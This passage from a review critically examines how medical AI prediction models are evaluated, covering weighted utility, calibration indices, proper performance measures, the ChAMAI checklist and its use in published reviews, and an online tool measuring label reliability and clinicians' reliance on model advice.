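Cabitza and Campagner's later score, weighted utility (wU), also relies on opinions about individual cases. *Weighted Utility* (Campagner, Conte and Cabitza, 2021) based it on how relevant and how risky users considered each validation case. *Decisions are not all equal* (Campagner, Sternini and Cabitza, 2022) used each case's relevance and how hesitant raters were when labelling it. Both papers present net benefit as a special case of wU.

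Campagner and colleagues also used weighted utility to train models. In the 2022 paper, this raised the AUC to 0.895, from 0.862 with other training targets. On cases the raters found more complex, it rose from 0.85 to 0.92. Both increases were statistically significant at the 5% level.

This is good evidence that raters' opinions contain information a model can learn from. It is weaker evidence that weighted utility measures usefulness, because the AUC ignores the consequences of errors. To show that weighted utility measures usefulness, researchers would have to find that models with higher weighted utility lead doctors to better decisions.

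### Calibration near the decision

Net benefit depends on whether a patient's predicted probability is above or below the threshold, so calibration errors matter most near the threshold. In the COVID-19 study, Cabitza and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which can't isolate those errors.

Suppose 10% of patients are ill. One model gives everyone a probability of 10%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. Another gives every ill patient 70% and every healthy patient 30%. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its probabilities are far too high on average. Both models have a Brier score of 0.09.

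The Brier score also depends on prevalence. The COVID-19 model had a better Brier score on Brazil-2 (0.10) than on the November patients from San Raffaele (0.14), although it detected only 31% of the infected patients in Brazil-2 and 85% of those at San Raffaele. Assigning every patient the prevalence as their probability of infection would have scored 0.13 on Brazil-2 and 0.25 at San Raffaele, so the model improved on that baseline by about a quarter and more than two-fifths, respectively. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) proposes a version that takes clinical utility into account.

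Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023), in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework*, measure calibration separately with an Estimated Calibration Index (ECI). They sort patients into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction, e, with the share of its patients who are ill, o. Their geometric definition simplifies to:

local ECI = 1 − |o − e| ÷ (e or 1 − e, whichever is larger)

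A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is the worst possible for that average prediction. The global ECI averages the scores of all bins, weighted by the number of patients in each. Separate indices cover the bins where the model's probabilities are too high and those where they are too low.

One of their examples is a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its global ECI was 0.850, but its local ECI was only 0.205 in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, just below the cut-off. The formula gives that result if the model put the average risk at 44% and none of the patients had pneumonia. The bin held 14 patients, about 2% of the 624 test images. With so few, the true share of ill patients could be as high as 23%, which is still about half of what the model predicted.

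Whether this matters depends on the risk level at which doctors would act. If they treated anyone with a risk above 10%, the relevant bins would be the lowest two, which scored 0.95 and 0.90. The 2026 editorial also calls for checking calibration around the thresholds that doctors use. *Integrating Calibration into the Evaluation of Clinical Utility* proposes building such a check into net benefit by penalizing calibration errors more heavily near those thresholds.

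Famiglini and colleagues also report that, in tests on simulated data with eight types of model, their index was less biased than the Expected Calibration Error, the usual measure in machine learning. But in the procedure they describe, every simulated case gets its most probable label, so a case with a 60% probability of being positive is always labelled positive. The "true" probabilities then don't match how often the outcome occurs, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

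Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot to any index because a single number doesn't show where the errors are or their direction. Local scores address much of that objection, but a plot with confidence intervals gives the same information and also shows how few patients some bins contain. Van Calster and colleagues use "ECI" for a different index, on which lower is better.

### Which scores should researchers report?

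Van Calster, Collins and colleagues judged 32 measures by two standards in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the final version of their guidance, published in the *Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. A measure should be "proper", meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives the correct probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the consequences of errors correctly. Seventeen measures met both standards, 14 met one, and the F1 score, which does not count healthy patients whom the model correctly clears, met neither.

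Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) failed the first standard at most thresholds that doctors would use. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX is an example. In a group of 894 women, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model had predicted. After Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, the model flagged about 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones at the 10% threshold. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the MCC from 0.63 to 0.48. But at that threshold one detected cancer is worth nine false alarms, so the extra detections slightly outweighed the extra false alarms, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444. The Brier score also improved.

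Accuracy can also mislead researchers choosing which variables to include in a model. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017) describes a simulation of 400 people in which age and sex both strongly affected the outcome, but the model that omitted sex had the highest accuracy.

H-accuracy and weighted utility are not among the 32 measures. H-accuracy would be proper in the form that matches net benefit, but not in the form Cabitza and Campagner used for the knee scans. The 2026 editorial has a similar weakness because it recommends reporting accuracy as well as net benefit at clinically relevant thresholds. The ADNEX example shows that accuracy at such thresholds can fall when a model improves.

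Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, recommended the MCC as a "standard measure for scientists of all fields". The editorial that Jurman later co-wrote faults it for varying with prevalence, and their own formula shows why:

MCC = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √[φ(1 − φ) ÷ β(1 − β)]

where β is the share of patients the model flags. For a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the MCC is 0.70 when half of the patients are ill, 0.47 when 10% are and 0.17 when 1% are. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85 throughout.

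Chicco and colleagues knew this and saw some merit in it, because the MCC is high only if most of the patients a model flags are ill, which is seldom true when a disease is rare. They made exceptions for datasets with an unrepresentative prevalence and for comparisons between datasets, and noted that the prevalence in many medical studies is arbitrary. They also assumed that both kinds of error matter equally. Jurman's two positions are therefore less contradictory than they look, but under those conditions the MCC suits few medical decisions, so recommending it to "all fields" was too broad.

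The dispute about the AUC is harder to settle. Van Calster and colleagues want every study to report it, together with a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for ill and healthy patients. The editorial calls the global AUC misleading and favors a local AUC or average net benefit. But if a model's probabilities are too low, the range of thresholds chosen for a local AUC covers the wrong part of the model's curve. Average net benefit is easier to defend, although it can hide that one model is better at low thresholds and another at high ones.

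Brazil-2 is a good reason to report both the AUC and net benefit. The AUC alone would not have shown the 259 missed infections, and if the hospital had seen only the standardized net benefit of 0.15, it might have rejected a model whose main fault may have been its cut-off.

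## The checklist for medical AI studies and the online assessment tool

By 2021, medical informatics journals were receiving more machine learning papers than their reviewers could properly assess. Cabitza and Campagner (2021), in *The need to separate the wheat from the chaff in medical informatics*, blamed the pressure to publish and how easy such studies are to produce. Anyone can download a public medical dataset and train a model on it, usually without knowing who labelled the cases or how. They proposed a checklist for the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* to help reviewers pick out the papers worth publishing and help authors check their own work before submitting it. They first called it the IJMEDI checklist, after the journal, and later ChAMAI, short for "checklist for assessment of medical AI".

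### Thirty items in six phases

The phases follow CRISP-DM, a standard description of the steps in a data-mining project. Twenty of the 30 items have high priority and are worth up to two points each. The other ten are worth up to one point each.

| Phase | Items | Maximum points | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 6 | 10 | patients, study design, setting, medical task |
| Data understanding | 3 | 6 | demographics, labels, variables |
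| Data preparation | 4 | 8 | outliers, missing values, pre-processing, imbalance between classes |
| Modeling | 3 | 6 | task, output, type of model |
| Validation | 7 | 12 | data splitting, training, calibration, internal and external validation, performance, notable errors |
| Deployment | 7 | 8 | users, utility, explainability, fairness, carbon footprint, shared code and data, use in practice |

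Under item 8, authors should report how many people labelled the cases, what expertise and instructions they had, how much they agreed, and how the team decided on the final label. Item 17 guards against data leakage by requiring authors to state that they split the data before processing it, for instance by filling in missing values. For calibration (item 19), they should give a Brier score and a calibration plot. All three items have high priority.

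External validation (item 21) is a low priority. Authors who validated their model externally should describe the outside data, including its size and its similarity to the training data, which Cabitza and Campagner suggest measuring with Ψ. If the model did as well on outside data as on its own, they should offer an explanation. Clinical utility (item 25), also a low priority, covers comparison with a simple baseline model, the choice of thresholds and, optionally, net benefit.

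This ranking is odd because Cabitza has spent years urging researchers to validate their models externally, yet a study gets no more credit for doing so than for reporting its carbon footprint. Under item 22, which has high priority, researchers report accuracy and the AUC, two scores that Cabitza criticized in 2026. Cabitza and Campagner don't explain their priorities. They may have thought few submissions could meet a stricter standard.

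### How the scoring works

Reviewers rate each item as adequate, needing minor revisions, or needing major revisions. Cabitza and Campagner consider a rating of major revisions a good reason to reject a paper unless its authors fix the problem, particularly if the item has high priority.

The updated *ChAMAI checklist* adds a scoring system for researchers who want to compare many published studies. The three ratings earn 2, 1 or 0 points on high-priority items and 1, 0.5 or 0 on the rest, for a maximum score of 50.

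Suppose a team trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Three radiologists labelled the images, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed, so it gets 1 point out of 2 for labels. The team didn't check calibration, so the paper gets 0 out of 2 for that. The team tested the model at two other hospitals and described their patients well, which adds 1 out of 1. The total is 2 out of 5. If the team had skipped the other hospitals but published a Brier score and a calibration plot, the paper would have scored 3.

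### What reviews found with it

Several research groups outside Milan have used the checklist to score published studies. The largest of three reviews from 2024, *Predicting adverse drug event using machine learning based on electronic health records*, covers 59 studies, which scored between 22 and 40 points and averaged 32.5. Together, the studies earned 100% of the available points for modeling and 99.5% for problem understanding, but only 37% for data preparation.

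The average in *AI-Based Noninvasive Blood Glucose Monitoring* was similar, at 33.5. Every low-priority item, including external validation and utility, needed major revisions in at least half of the studies.

Seven studies in *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* scored much lower, averaging 20.8. They received 93% of the points for modeling, but about 20% for data preparation, 20% for validation and 14% for deployment.

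These results fit Cabitza's complaint that researchers focus more on their algorithms than on testing them. But the modeling points are also the easiest to earn, because authors only have to state the task, the output and the type of model.

Comparisons between the reviews are risky. The two raters in the glucose review reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate agreement within one project, and raters on different projects may differ more. The low scores for lung-sound studies could therefore reflect strict raters as well as weak studies.

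Some reviewers also change the scoring rules. *Artificial Intelligence on Diagnostic Aid of Leprosy* gave every item a maximum of one point, which removed the weighting by priority.

### What a total score can hide

*Assessing the efficacy of machine learning algorithms for syncope classification* rates a study as low quality if it scores below 40% of the available points and high quality if it scores 70% or more. One of the lung-sound studies scored 24 out of 50, which is medium quality on that scale, although it earned only 1 of the 12 points for validation. A study could still score 48 with no external validation and no discussion of utility, or with excellent documentation but unreliable labels.

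Peer reviewers who follow the advice to reject papers with a serious fault would reject a study with bad labels, but a score that adds up points lacks that safeguard.

PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies, works differently. It has 16 questions about how a team developed its model and 18 about how the team evaluated it. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcomes and analysis. In *AI Predictive Models for Discharge Disposition*, a review of models for knee replacement patients, a single answer of "no" or "probably no" put a study at high risk of bias. *AI for Prognosis Among People Living With HIV* describes a similar rule, under which high concern about any of the four areas means high concern about the model's development overall. Good marks elsewhere can't make up for one serious flaw, but the verdict doesn't distinguish a study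 with one flaw from a study with ten.

TRIPOD+AI has a narrower purpose. Its 27 main items list what authors should report, from the title to the discussion. *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores*, a 2025 review of models for heart patients, gave one point for each item reported and used the original PROBAST separately to judge bias.

Cabitza and Campagner meant ChAMAI to measure methodological soundness, but most of its items check whether a paper describes or discusses something. A thoroughly documented model with an AUC of 0.55 could therefore score 50, while a model that works well could fail because it is badly documented.

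Quality ratings can also depend on the tool used. The 59 studies of adverse drug events scored about 65% on ChAMAI, which is medium quality, but the same reviewers rated their quality "generally high" with an older tool from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

Researchers have many alternatives to this checklist, and Cabello and colleagues (2025) counted 46 tools for reporting or appraising medical AI studies. In *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies* (2023), Klement and El Emam rated 27 publications containing such guidelines on how carefully the guidelines were developed, giving credit for steps such as consulting a representative panel of experts and piloting the checklist. Cabitza and Campagner's editorial scored 4.5 out of 9, while PROBAST scored 9 and the 2015 version of TRIPOD scored 7. Klement and El Emam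 therefore left the editorial out when they merged the best guidelines into a single list. They rated only how the checklist was developed, so the low score doesn't show that any of its 30 items is wrong.

*APPRAISE-AI Tool for Quantitative Evaluation of AI Studies for Clinical Decision Support* describes a rival scoring system that gives three points for external validation and one for internal validation. Its developers tested it by having three experts independently rate sepsis studies, while Cabitza and Campagner's editorial contains no comparable test.

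Klement and El Emam cite evidence that studies following reporting guidelines are reported more completely and cited more often, but this is not evidence that the models work better.

### Six modules on one website

Cabitza's laboratory also offers a free, open-source online tool that calculates many of his group's scores. Natali and colleagues divide it into six dimensions:

- robustness, shown in the potential robustness and external performance diagrams
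- data similarity, measured by Ψ
- calibration, measured by the Brier score and the Estimated Calibration Index
- utility, measured by weighted utility and net benefit
- label reliability
- human interaction, meaning the effect of the model's advice on people's decisions

Each module works separately, since few teams have the data for all six. Some displays are deliberately vague. For similarity, users see the value of Ψ and a colourful picture that becomes noisier as Ψ falls. Natali and colleagues hope that a less immediate display will make people think harder, but they don't report testing this with users.

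### How far to trust the labels

Two radiologists may agree because both recognized the disease, because both guessed, or because both made the same mistake. The label reliability score tries to take these possibilities into account by combining the raters' agreement with their confidence and competence:

1. Adjust each rater's stated confidence, c, for the possibility of a guess: c ÷ [c + (1 − c) × p]. Here p is the chance of picking that label at random, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no diagnosis.
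2. For each pair of raters who agree on a case, multiply their adjusted confidences. A pair that disagrees gets 0.
3. Discount the result by the probability that the agreed label is right: a₁a₂ ÷ [a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)], where a₁ and a₂ are the two raters' accuracies.
4. Average over all pairs and cases.

Suppose two radiologists agree on 90% of scans, are always 80% confident, and are each right 85% of the time. Their adjusted confidence is 0.89, so each agreement scores 0.89², or 0.79. The probability that an agreed label is right is 0.97, which reduces the score to 0.77. They disagree on the other 10% of scans, which lowers the final score to 0.69.

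Natali and colleagues consider data with a score below 0.67 unreliable for most practical purposes. They advise caution in sensitive uses such as medicine when the score is between 0.67 and 0.8, and regard anything above 0.8 as sufficient or good. They apply the same cut-offs to the raw percentage of agreement, which is 0.90 in this example, so the labels would count as good by raw agreement but doubtful by the score.

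The score also depends on how honestly raters judge their own certainty. If both radiologists claimed to be certain every time, it would rise to 0.87 even if their labels stayed the same. Competence is hard to measure too, because there is often no more reliable set of labels to check raters against. One option is to compare each rater with the majority of the others, but this counts mistakes shared by most raters as competence.

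Gu and colleagues objected in 2022 that datasets rarely include the information needed to calculate this score. Natali and colleagues reply that the score seems to have encouraged people to collect more of that information, but they give no figures.

The tool also has a chart for estimating a model's real accuracy from the reliability of its labels. Natali and colleagues write that researchers consistently overestimate performance when they ignore unreliable labels. This happens with models that have learned the raters' mistakes. If a model matches 98% of labels for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but only 85% of those labels are right, its real accuracy must be between 83% and 87%. Random errors in the labels make a good model look less accurate than it is, because its correct answers are counted as errors when the labels are wrong.

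### Before and after the model's advice

The last module measures whether a model improves the decisions of the people who use it. A clinician first judges each case alone, then sees the model's advice and makes a final decision. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The four in which the first judgement and the advice differ are the most informative. The last column gives invented results for a radiologist who reads 100 scans.

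| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Name | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | beneficial over-reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 5 |

On another 70 scans, the radiologist and the model were both right, and on the last five both were wrong. The radiologist kept the initial answer each time. Accuracy therefore rose from 80% to 86%, a difference Natali and colleagues call the decision benefit.

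They also calculate three odds ratios. Automation bias compares the times the clinician gave in to wrong advice with the times the clinician resisted it:

automation bias = [over ÷ (N − over)] ÷ [self ÷ (N − self)]

Here "over" is the number of cases of detrimental over-reliance, "self" is the number of cases of beneficial self-reliance, and N is the number of decisions. The radiologist's result is (4/96) ÷ (6/94), or 0.65. A value above 1 would indicate automation bias.

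The same calculation for right advice, with the 5 rejections replacing the 4 and the 10 corrections replacing the 6, gives 0.47 for "detrimental algorithmic aversion". The third ratio, technology impact, divides the odds of an error without the model by the odds with it. Here it is (20/80) ÷ (14/86), or 1.54. A value above 1 means that errors were less likely with the model.

The radiologist abandoned a correct judgement in four of the ten cases where wrong advice contradicted it, yet the automation bias ratio was 0.65, which looks reassuring. The measures also give a missed tumour and a false alarm equal weight, which is a strange choice for a tool meant to take evaluation "beyond accuracy".

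Another problem is that the clinician looks at every case twice. Some people would correct their own mistakes on a second look without any advice, so the measured improvement can include changes the model didn't cause. A control group that reconsidered its answers without seeing the model's output would show how much of the change was due to the advice.

No group outside Cabitza's appears to have published a test of the online tool. Natali and colleagues explain its calculations and invite others to validate it, but they report no trial of whether people who use the tool choose better models.

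### What journals should require

In the June 2026 editorial, Cabitza and colleagues argue that leading journals should accept studies only if authors validate their models externally on sufficiently large independent datasets, test their robustness across different settings and patient groups, and report calibration and uncertainty openly. The editorial gives no minimum dataset size, although the sample-size formulas that Cabitza's team used in 2021 could be used to set one.

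No journal appears to require all of this. Cabitza and colleagues don't name one that does, or announce such a rule for the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, which published the editorial. In 2021, Cabitza and Campagner only invited the journal's authors to submit a completed checklist with their manuscripts. The checklist would also need changes before editors could use it to enforce the new demands, because it lists external validation as low priority and requires confidence intervals only "whenever possible".

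A blanket rule would exclude early work on new models, for which Collins and colleagues consider external validation wasteful. Journals could avoid this by applying the rule only to papers that present a model as ready for use with patients.
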